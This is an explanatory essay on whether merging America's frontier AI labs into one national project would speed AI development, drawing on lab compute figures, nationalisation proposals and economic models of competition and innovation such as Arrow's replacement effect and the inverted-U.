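# Rival AI labs or a single national project: whether competition makes AI development faster

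## What is being compared

Several American companies compete to build the most capable AI systems. Since 2024, various writers, officials and politicians have proposed bringing that work under the federal government, mostly for reasons of national security, safety or public control. Some propose a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A narrower question is whether one project would reach a given level of AI capability sooner than several rivals would. Economists have asked a similar question about ordinary industries, and one well-known finding, the inverted-U, is that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. How either arrangement would affect the risk of an AI catastrophe is a separate question.

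### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text or completes tasks well. Much of the work comes before the big training run, when researchers think of changes to the algorithms or the data, write code to try them, and run experiments to see which ones help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and that chips are not much use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. Once a model is ready, the lab tests it and sells access to it.

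All of this requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses to train, test and run its models. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to publish how much of their compute goes to serving customers, checking for misuse, research that makes models more capable, and other research, and how much sits idle. The research share is the fraction used for research that makes models more capable. Anthropic has the best public figures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most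 of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for customers, or roughly 60 to 40. These research figures appear to include safety work, so the research share is slightly lower. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in one week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

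Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers and engineers used to do. The labs have moved part of the way toward this. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's model Claude supplies more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results on a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's findings using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test fifteen months later.

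An AI that writes code and reruns experiments still does less than one that decides what to work on. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Anthropic's distinction between AI that "collaborates" with human researchers and AI that "leads", which would make consequential decisions such as the direction of the research. In the July week that EconoTimes covered, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. The far end of the scale is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs its own successor with no human help. Anthropic said nobody had achieved this yet.

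### The American labs in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. All five belong to American companies.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in annual rate of revenue within about a year. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's rate at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year, and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, says that Anthropic then struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and blames a period when its models performed less well in practice.

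Revenue is a poor measure of capability, but Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, say that the best models "largely perform and behave similarly" and put Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind. Economists would describe the top American labs as neck-and-neck, or close to it, and their theories' predictions depend a good deal on how close the competitors are.

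### Proposals for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). In his account, scientists and officials come to agree that AI far smarter than humans is close. Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He called this a prediction, not a recommendation, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

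His reasons concern spies, safety and the chain of command more than speed, although he does want to gather the best scientists and "use every GPU we can find". He also does not think governments move quickly. He recalls that the first American uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and that Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard believed slow officials had delayed the bomb project by at least a year.

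Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race other countries to advanced AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes the line as an example of a nuclear analogy that she thinks is misdirecting policy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the same recommendation and bases its own case on espionage, saying that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

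In 2026 the debate turned to who should own the labs. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in the labs, and spoke of a "partnership". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both, along with a warning from Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, that "people who want to nationalize" had momentum. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. David Sacks, the former AI czar, feared a central government AI with power over what people read and believe.

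The debate has continued since. In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if investors abandon them. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* for public ownership without waiting for a crash.

### Three arrangements that "merger" can mean

People use "merger" and "nationalisation" for arrangements that would leave very different amounts of rivalry behind.

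- One plan: a single organisation holds all the compute, employs all the staff and follows one research programme.
- Rival teams: a single organisation owns everything, but several teams inside it compete to reach the same goal, with their own budgets and methods.
- Directed firms: the labs remain separate companies, and the state steers them through contracts, rules, security requirements or shareholdings.

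A single national project here means one organisation that holds what the rival labs now hold separately. It could follow one plan or run rival teams. Separate firms under government direction would not count as a single project. Aschenbrenner covers most of these arrangements within a few paragraphs. He writes of labs merging, but also compares the result to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are separate firms that bid against each other. Schneier and Sanders want "scientific cooperation rather than corporate competition", which sounds like one plan, but they also refer to agencies in the plural.

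Senator Sanders's bill falls between rival labs and a single project, because it would keep the firms separate but give one fund half of each. A fund that owns half of both OpenAI and Anthropic gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it might use its votes to reduce competition between them without merging them.

*Soft Nationalization* argues that the United States will end up with directed firms. It calls government consolidation of frontier AI "legally, politically, and practically unlikely", given more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and expects the government to gain control of the labs step by step. If this argument is right, claims about a single plan concern a fairly remote possibility.

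### Two meanings of speed

"Faster" can mean that the first lab to reach a particular capability gets there sooner, or that the whole field produces more advances per year. A single national project could be faster than rival labs by one measure and slower by the other. The first measure matters most to people worried about which country will be first, and the second to people who want cheaper and better AI in general.

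Suppose, with invented numbers, that four equal labs each make ten advances a year. Five are obvious next steps that all four labs find, and the other five are unique to each lab. Together, the labs produce 25 different advances a year, five shared and 20 unique. Suppose also that a single project formed by merging the labs would duplicate nothing but move more slowly, making 20 advances a year, and that one organisation must have 60 advances to build the capability in question.

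| Arrangement | Years until someone has the capability | Different advances per year, whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs, no copying | 6 | 25 |
| Four labs, instant copying | 2.4 | 25 |
| One project | 3 | 20 |

If rival labs keep their secrets, a single national project reaches the goal in half the time they would take, even though the country produces fewer advances overall. The labs are faster and also produce more advances if they copy each other immediately. The two approaches are equally fast when each lab picks up two thirds of what only its rivals have found. The result therefore depends a good deal on the copying rate, which is how fast a follower catches up by learning from the leader without doing the research itself.

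Competition can also bring one result sooner but produce less of everything else. Four labs pursuing the same goal may reach it early, because only the luckiest has to get there quickly, while they neglect the other work that a broader programme would have produced.

Neither meaning covers when the public gets the technology. A project with no competitor could develop a capability early but sell it late or not at all.

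### How merging could change speed

Merging the labs would act on speed through at least five channels, and they do not all push the same way.

The simplest argument for a merger is that it would give one project more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. On those figures, pooling all five would give a project at most about three to five times what OpenAI had alone. A government could exceed that by also taking over chips from outside these labs.

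What would three to five times the compute buy? Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If compute grew three- to fivefold and research labour stayed the same, progress would be about 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast. If labour grew in the same proportion, progress would be three to five times as fast, because the formula's exponents for compute and labour add up to one. For the same reason, a project formed by merging four equal labs would progress four times as fast as each lab alone, which equals their combined rate. In this formula, merging therefore lets one project reach a given level sooner but doesn't increase total progress. The formula also leaves out the difficulty of coordinating a larger organisation, so it overstates the benefit of merging.

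A merger could speed up AI development by reducing duplicated work. Rival labs that keep their work secret run many of the same experiments and train similar models. Schneier and Sanders would end these "perpetually dueling training runs", but they would also spend less on training overall, and a project does not get faster if it doesn't reinvest what it saves.

The share of compute used for research could rise or fall under a national project. A taxpayer-funded project would not need customers to pay for its chips. If a lab uses a third of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research, moving all of it to research would raise research compute by half, which in Greenblatt's formula makes progress about 20% faster. That gain is modest compared with the gain from pooling, and the lab would give up its revenue to get it. The share could also fall sharply. Dean and Larsen, who want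 to slow AI development, illustrate their scheme with a lab that cuts capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. A government in charge of the only project could order such a cut immediately.

Merging labs under one plan reduces the number of independent attempts, which matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues more generally that markets are a "discovery process", and that officials who pick which technical solutions to develop would replace it with political judgement. Rival teams inside one project would keep some variety of approaches, as long as the project's managers kept funding them.

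The last factor is how hard an organisation tries, and there is a clear case that rivalry increases it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to automate its own research, and that its business will lose to rivals if it fails. Some of that is salesmanship, since a prospectus is written for investors. Still, a company that expects to lose unless it moves quickly has a reason to hurry. A single national project would need a different reason, most likely competition with China.

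### Forethought's analysis, and a reply to it

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, weighs several of these effects. It starts by presuming that pooling compute would speed the United States up. It then lists effects that could slow the country down, including more bureaucracy, less innovation with fewer projects, and the chance that a merger would provoke China into hindering American development, for example by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. It does not quantify any of these effects and concludes that the net effect is unclear.

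The objections about bureaucracy and lost innovation apply mainly to merging the labs into a single project with no internal competition. Forethought says that teams within a single project might still race each other, and that the government can be deeply involved through defence contracts or partnerships without merging the labs. It also describes a hybrid in which a central project does only the initial large-scale training and the safety tests, then shares models close to its best with private companies that refine and sell them.

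According to the note, if a merger gave the United States a bigger lead over China, the country could slow down later, so the merger might bring human-level AI sooner but superintelligence later. Alternatively, China might merge its own labs in response, and both countries would speed up with the gap unchanged. On balance, Forethought leans against centralising because it would concentrate power, a concern that has little to do with speed.

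A reader who commented on the note went further, arguing that full consolidation would more likely slow AI development down. The commenter said progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, which experiments to run and how to debug a training run. A badly run organisation could therefore get less done than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget, and a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors. The commenter also saw less need for a state project than in the 1940s, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to build AGI and capital markets can fund it.

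This argument is about the date, because the best-run lab sets it and the badly run ones do not hold it back. Its strength depends on how much management quality varies between labs. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a lab's speed is multiplied by it. The best of four labs then averages 0.8 and a lone project 0.5, an advantage of 1.6 times, well short of the fourfold gain that Greenblatt's formula gives to four equal labs that merge. The commenter must therefore believe that the gap between good and bad management is much wider than that, or that a merged project would waste much of what it pooled. Both are plausible for an organisation hurriedly assembled from companies that dislike each other. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed with the comment, but had not thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have, and could imagine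 changing their mind if it had a lot more.

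## Why a firm without rivals may innovate less, or more

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether firms innovate more when they have rivals. Their theories concern firms that seek profit, so they apply most directly to today's frontier labs and to a merged commercial lab, meaning one company that has absorbed the others and still sells its models. A state project that earns no profit would need other motives. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of these theories, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research, minus what it would earn if it did not. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a firm that doesn't invest.

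### The replacement effect

A firm that already earns profits gains less from an innovation that displaces them than a newcomer would, which economists call the replacement effect. For example, if a monopolist's business is worth 100 and an innovation costing 80 would make it worth 150, the monopolist would gain only 50, so it declines. A newcomer that could take over the market would invest because it would gain the full 150.

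Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, proved that a monopolist always has less to gain from inventing a cheaper way to make an existing product than an inventor who collects royalties from many competing firms. He assumed that only the monopolist could invent in the monopolized industry.

Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of 400. Competing firms charge 60, sell 40 units in total and make no profit.

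| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Gain of an inventor in the competitive industry |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 |

Economists call a cost cut to 10 a drastic innovation because the inventor can charge the full monopoly price, here 55, without competition from the old method, which costs 60. The inventor's gain then exceeds the monopolist's by 400, the profit the monopolist was already earning, and the gap can't be larger than that. In percentage terms, though, the gap shrinks as the invention gets bigger. The inventor gains 78% more than the monopolist from the small improvement and 25% more from the drastic one.

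AI revenue has been growing fast, which weakens the replacement effect. Even a monopolist that expected its revenue to grow as Anthropic's has since early 2025 would have given up very little by replacing the models it had then. The effect would hold a merged commercial lab back more once its revenue was large and growing slowly.

New models do displace old ones. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) notes that GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months in 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months. But a lab in that position has no safe income to protect, because its rivals will take its customers if it does nothing.

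A merged commercial lab could wait longer before replacing a model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5, and made about $2 billion in gross profit while GPT-5 was its flagship. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion. A lab with no serious competitor could keep selling the model for those ten months, and perhaps raise the price.

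One main objection to applying Arrow's result here is that his monopolist faces no threat of entry. Arrow said that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers with their own inventions can challenge, should count as closer to competition. If Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind, a merger of American labs would not create the kind of monopoly he had in mind unless the government also kept those competitors away from American customers.

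The other objection is that Arrow's proof is about making the same product more cheaply, while AI labs sell new products. A monopolist that sells both an old and a new product can charge different customers different prices, and Gilbert describes models in which it gains more from a new product than a newcomer would. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopoly with a duopoly in one such model and finds that the monopoly has the stronger incentive exactly when the new product is better than the old one. AI labs do sell old and new models together, as OpenAI did when it kept offering GPT-4o after GPT-5 came out. However, Gilbert concludes that competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive if sellers of the old product compete hard and the new product makes it obsolete. AI labs compete hard, but their older models keep selling for a while, so Arrow's conclusion that competition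 gives the stronger incentive is less certain for AI than for cheaper production methods.

### Profits as reward and as funding

Joseph Schumpeter took almost the opposite view in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought large firms with some market power were responsible for much of the progress economists credited to competition. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, find two arguments in his work. A firm will only pay for research if it expects a period of extra profit afterwards, and competition can shorten or eliminate that period. Competition also leaves firms with less money to spend on research.

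The claim that tougher competition discourages innovation by lowering its reward is now called the Schumpeterian effect. It appears in recent models of the AI industry. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), AI providers whose customers can switch without friction cut prices until none earns anything, and then leave the market. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition between them can make revenue rise more slowly as both increase capability, and a small enough market supports only one developer.

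GPT-5 fits this pattern quite well, since a competitor overtook it before it had earned back its cost. But how hard a lab works depends on how much more it earns by being ahead, not on its average profit. Griffith and Van Reenen describe this as a trade-off in which competition lowers the average reward for research but raises the return to additional research. When customers switch easily, a slightly better model attracts more of them, though each brings in less money.

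Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues on similar grounds that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. He says a firm has a strong incentive to innovate if a better product would win it many profitable sales and rivals couldn't quickly copy that product. A frontier lab can win many sales with a better product, but its rivals can copy it quickly. A merged commercial lab would have no domestic rivals to copy it, but it would have fewer sales left to win because it would already have most of the customers. If labs copy each other within weeks, protection against copying could still bring a large gain. Shapiro nevertheless thinks regulators should presume that a merger between two of very few research rivals will slow innovation, unless the firms can show that it would greatly reduce copying or combine complementary skills.

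Schumpeter's argument about funding looks weaker now. Shapiro says that modern capital markets, including venture capital, have made the argument much less important, and Griffith and Van Reenen point out that a firm with a profitable idea can borrow or sell shares. OpenAI did not need past profits to fund its research. According to Sevilla and colleagues, it took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent nearly $9 billion of that running its models. The remaining $4 billion or so would have covered less than a third of its estimated $15 billion in research and development, even with no other expenses.

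Investors paid the difference because they expected profits later. Outside capital can therefore replace past profits, but it would eventually stop if competition destroyed the expected ones. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), written before Anthropic filed its prospectus, warned that public investors would demand growing earnings and wider margins.

Arrow argued that investors may hold back even from good research projects because they cannot easily tell whether a failure came from bad luck or bad decisions, and protecting managers against failure weakens their motive to succeed. He thought large corporations partly solved this problem by acting as their own insurers, since they ran many projects that were each small compared with the company's revenue. Google and Meta can do something similar with advertising income. A merged commercial lab could too, which would help if investors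 lost patience with AI, but this is a weak reason to merge while investors are willing to fund years of losses.

### Paying to keep a rival out

The monopolist in Arrow's model can turn down an innovation because nobody else will make it. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a case where another firm might. A monopolist and a newcomer bid for a patent on a new technology, and the firm that spends more on research is certain to get it.

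Suppose a monopoly is worth 150 and two competing firms would be worth 60 each. The newcomer will bid up to 60 for the patent. The monopolist will bid up to 90, because it has 150 if it wins and 60 if it loses, so it gets the patent. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever two competitors together earn less than one monopolist, which is normally the case because competitors cut each other's prices. This does not hold for a drastic innovation, which makes the old product worthless and would let the newcomer earn as much as the monopolist.

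The result makes monopoly look better for innovation than it did in Arrow's account, but only if the monopolist then uses the patented technology. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, notes that it may not want to, and could win the patent just to stop anyone else from having it. Leaving the patent unused would delay the technology's arrival.

The monopolist must also block every way into the market. Vickers calculates the cost of doing this when any one of several patents would let a newcomer in. The monopolist has to win all of them, and the newcomer would pay up to the full value of entry for any one. In an example with two patents, keeping the newcomer out would cost the monopolist 120, more than the 90 it is worth. Blocking is cheaper if entry would start a price war, because the newcomer would then gain little from entering.

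Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the winner of a patent race might sell its patent. If it could, a newcomer better at research would always win the race, and the market would still end up with a single producer. Vickers thought the objection rarely mattered because competition authorities would be unlikely to allow the sale. That answer would be less convincing in a country that had just let its leading AI labs merge.

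The pre-emption argument does not fit a frontier lab today, because no lab has a monopoly to defend. A merged commercial lab would have one and would have reason to spend money protecting it, but no single patent would stop everyone else from training a good model. Foreign labs, open-source developers and former employees with a new company could still enter the market. The merged lab's best defence would probably be to keep improving its own models or to ask the government to restrict competitors, and only the first would help AI development go faster.

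### Reinganum's reply

Real research does not reward the highest bidder with certainty. Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 with a model in which spending more only raises a firm's arrival rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that it makes the advance. Vickers sets out the model and gives his own proof of the main result. For a drastic innovation, the incumbent chooses its arrival rate x to maximise

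(π + xV − c(x)) / (x + y + r).

Here π is the incumbent's present profit per year, V is the value of winning, c(x) is the yearly cost of research, y is the newcomer's arrival rate and r is the interest rate. The newcomer's formula is the same, except that x and y are swapped and π is left out, because the newcomer earns nothing yet. The incumbent does less research because it keeps earning its old profits until someone succeeds, so it loses less from delay.

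The size of the effect depends a lot on whether there is a race. The figures below come from solving the model with made-up numbers. Winning is worth 100, the incumbent earns 5 a year, interest is 10%, and each firm must spend 50x² a year on research to achieve an arrival rate of x.

| Who does the research | Arrival rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist with no rival | 0.23 | 4.3 years |
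| The same monopolist, after taking over a second research team | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
| One firm with no old profits and no rival | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
| The monopolist racing a newcomer | 0.66 and 0.69 | 9 months |

A monopolist's existing profits slow its innovation, but the lack of competition slows it much more. In a race, those profits hardly matter because the incumbent expects to lose them soon anyway, and the newcomer wins only 51% of the time. A monopolist that takes over the second team speeds up, but it is still far slower than two firms racing each other.

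Competition looks better than it should in this example because the loser gets nothing, which gives both firms a strong incentive to win, and because each firm can buy as much research as it wants without raising the other's costs. Two labs that needed the same scarce chips could not both triple their effort. The example also leaves out any gain from the two teams sharing ideas.

Reinganum's result does not hold for every innovation. If the old product remains a close substitute, the monopolist again has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain, and Gilbert reports that plausible examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the newcomer are easy to find. Gilbert and Newbery also replied that Reinganum had changed the order of moves, because her firms choose their spending at the same time, while the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model could commit in advance.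 Vickers concluded that both uncertainty and the order of moves matter. He found none of the possible orders satisfactory, partly because an incumbent in the simple bidding model would do better to move second, which is strange in a race.

Success in AI research is uncertain, so Reinganum's model fits it better than an auction does. It is less clear that the advances are drastic. Rival labs' best models perform about equally well, and no lab has put the others out of business by releasing a better one. If there were a newcomer, a merged commercial lab would have good reason to outspend it on advances of this size. But the newcomer would have the stronger incentive to develop a system so much better that nobody would pay for anything else.

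### The quiet life

The firms discussed so far all try to make as much money as possible, but managers may prefer an easier time. The economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Economists call the waste that results when managers take it easy managerial slack.

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, described one way competition could reduce managerial slack. When costs fall across a whole industry, well-run firms expand and prices drop, so a lazy manager cannot quietly use up the savings as a lazy monopolist can. Hart's assumption that costs fall for all firms together suits AI labs well, since cheaper chips and published methods help all of them at once.

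Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, showed that competition could instead make the problem worse if managers had different preferences from those Hart assumed. He took this as a sign that economists did not yet understand how competition affects managers. Golan, Parlour and Rajan (2015), in *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance*, pointed out that competition also makes it harder to infer from a firm's results what its manager did, so getting managers to work hard costs more. A fall in OpenAI's sales, for instance, could mean that OpenAI did badly or that Google did well.

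Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997) describes two opposing effects of competition on managers' effort. Competition makes a firm more likely to go under, so its managers work harder to prevent that. It also lowers profits, so the owners have less to gain by paying for the extra work. In one example, effort rises as the first few competitors join a monopolist and falls once competition becomes too intense. Fear of closure is a reasonable assumption for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relied on investors, but much less so for the labs inside Google and Meta. A merged commercial lab would have little to fear unless foreign competitors could take its customers.

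Merging labs would also remove a useful comparison. *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell, 2001) argues that the trouble with a monopoly is that it cannot set its top managers against each other in a contest. Today a lab's owner can compare its models with a rival's and ask why they are worse. Rival teams within a merged lab would restore some of this comparison at lower levels, but the lab would still have only one chief executive.

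All of this assumes that managers would like to do less. That seems to describe the founders of the frontier labs poorly, since many of them were in a hurry to build AI long before there was much money in it. It might better describe whoever is running a merged lab ten years after the merger.

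## The inverted-U between competition and innovation

Arrow's replacement effect suggests that competition encourages innovation, while Schumpeter's argument suggests the opposite. The evidence was long divided too. Early studies comparing industries usually found less innovation where competition was tougher, but two British studies in the 1990s found more. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) proposed that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, which could explain both results.

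Both supporters and opponents of merging AI labs could cite this curve. Less competition would speed the labs up if competition is already past the peak, and slow them down if it is still below it.

### Two firms on a ladder

In the model, each of many industries has two firms that sell identical products but may have different costs. An innovation moves a firm up one step, which cuts its unit cost by a fixed proportion. The two firms are always either level (neck-and-neck) or one step apart.

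The gap never exceeds one step, because if the leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the technology the leader just left behind. The leader would gain nothing from another innovation, so it does no research until the follower catches up.

Four quantities determine how much research everyone else does:

- The leader's profit, p. The leader sets its price just low enough to keep the follower out of the market, so the follower earns nothing.
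- The strength of competition, D. Level firms may collude to keep prices up, and each earns (1 − D)p. With full collusion D is 0.5, and each firm earns half of what a leader would. With no collusion D is 1, and they cut prices until neither earns anything.
- The copying rate, h. This is the chance per unit of time that the follower draws level by copying, even if it spends nothing on research.
- The cost of research. An arrival rate of n costs n²/2, so doubling the rate costs four times as much.

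A firm keeps adding research until a little more would cost as much as it is likely to bring in. A level firm that gets ahead raises its profit from (1 − D)p to p, a gain of Dp. If firms care about future profits as much as present ones (a discount rate of zero), the research of each level firm, n0, satisfies

n0²/2 + h·n0 = D·p, so n0 = √(h² + 2Dp) − h.

A firm that is level with its rivals does more research when competition is tougher, because level firms that compete hard earn little and have more to gain by getting ahead. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A level firm does less research when copying is fast, because any lead it wins will end sooner.

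The follower's research, m, is

m = √(h² + n0² + 2p) − h − n0.

This falls as n0 rises, so tougher competition makes followers do less research. A follower that catches up becomes one of two level firms, which earn less profit when competition is tougher. This is the Schumpeterian effect, but here it applies only to firms that are behind.

### Why the curve bends

Tougher competition raises research in level industries and lowers it in the others. The overall effect depends on how many industries are in each state, and competition changes those numbers too.

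A level industry becomes unlevel at the rate 2n0, because either firm can get ahead. An unlevel industry becomes level at the rate m + h, when the follower catches up through research or copying. In the long run equal numbers of industries move each way, so the share of industries that are level is (m + h)/(2n0 + m + h). Adding up the steps that all firms take gives total innovation:

I = 4·n0·(m + h)/(2·n0 + m + h).

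When competition is weak, firms with equal technology have little reason to get ahead, so they stay level for a long time. More competition gives them more reason to innovate. When competition is intense, one firm soon takes the lead, but then the follower has little reason to catch up and the leader has no reason to innovate further. Industries stay in that state for a long time, and more competition keeps them there longer.

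Each industry alternates between the two states, so innovation is fastest when neither lasts too long. Under the formulas, innovation peaks where n0 equals m + h, at which point exactly one third of industries are level. Tougher competition increases innovation if firms are level more than a third of the time and reduces it if they are level less often.

The total rate of innovation in this model, I, includes catching up, which doesn't advance the best available technology. But each catch-up is followed by exactly one new advance, so the best available technology improves at half the rate of I. Anything that raises I therefore also means that somebody reaches a given level of technology sooner.

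### A worked example

Suppose that p is 0.5, which in this model means that each step doubles productivity. The table shows what happens at three copying rates.

| Copying rate h | Competition D | Research by a level firm, n0 | Research by a follower, m | Share of time level | Total innovation, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 31% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 |
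| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 45% | 0.78 |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 33% | 0.82 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 29% | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 62% | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 44% | 0.91 |

Going from full collusion to none reduces innovation by 7% when copying is slow and increases it by 24% when copying is fast. At the middle copying rate, innovation rises by 4% until competition (D) reaches about 0.8, then falls by 1%. This inverted-U appears only when the copying rate (h) is between about 0.14 and 0.47. More competition always reduces innovation at lower copying rates and always increases it at higher ones.

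Competition encourages research more when copying is faster, for two reasons. Faster copying keeps bringing firms back level, where competition encourages research. It also makes the follower's own research, which competition discourages, less important. Copying accounts for about a fifth of all catching up in the slow-copying rows, half to three fifths in the middle rows, and about three quarters or more in the fast ones.

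The size of each step also matters. If a step raised productivity by only 10%, a lead would be worth much less, and competition would help at every level once h exceeded about 0.2.

Some of the benefit of copying comes from the model's assumption that leaders stop doing research. With no collusion, fast copying cuts a level firm's research from 0.90 to 0.52, but the frontier still advances faster because copying ends the periods when nobody is trying to advance it. Leading AI labs keep doing research, so copying would help less among them than it does in the model.

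Schmutzler, in *The Relation Between Competition and Innovation*, used a more general framework and found something close to the opposite. In his framework, competition is less likely to increase investment in research when one firm's research spills over strongly to others. He also found that competition is more likely to raise the investment of leaders than of laggards, a possibility that the 2005 model excludes because its leaders never invest. The effect of the copying rate therefore depends on how a model treats copying and leadership, so it would be unwise to apply it to AI as a general law.

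### The British data

To test the model, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues collected data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. The sample consisted of firms whose names began with A to L, plus all the firms that spent heavily on research. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per firm in each industry, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often.

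The economists measured competition using profit margins. They took each firm's operating profit, subtracted an estimated cost of capital, and divided the result by sales. They then averaged these margins across the industry and subtracted the average from one, so an industry with a 10% margin scores 0.9 and one with no margin scores 1.

The fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5%, close to that of the median industry, and is fairly flat near the peak. According to the published coefficients, an industry one standard deviation from the peak (2.3 percentage points of margin) has about 10% fewer patents than one at the peak. The curve implies 70% fewer patents at the least competitive end of the sample, where margins are 13%, and about 30% fewer at the most competitive end, where margins are 1%. Too little competition therefore appears to reduce patenting more than too much does, although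 few industries were at either extreme.

Margins can be a result of innovation as well as a cause. A firm with a successful invention may drive out its rivals and raise its prices, which would make competition look worse for innovation than it really is. To get around this, the economists used changes in competition that came from government policy and had little obvious connection with how innovative an industry already was. These were the Thatcher government's privatisations, in industries such as steel and telecoms; the European Single Market programme, which lowered trade barriers more in some industries than in others; and remedies that followed investigations by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, for example in brewing. Using these policy changes hardly altered the estimated curve.

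The data also fit the model's predictions that tougher competition widens the average technological gap between firms and that the curve is higher and steeper in industries where firms are technologically close. The first result is a little surprising, because competition could be expected to drive out the least efficient firms and narrow the gap.

The results were weaker when the economists measured innovation by research spending instead of patents. The shape was the same, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were not statistically significant.

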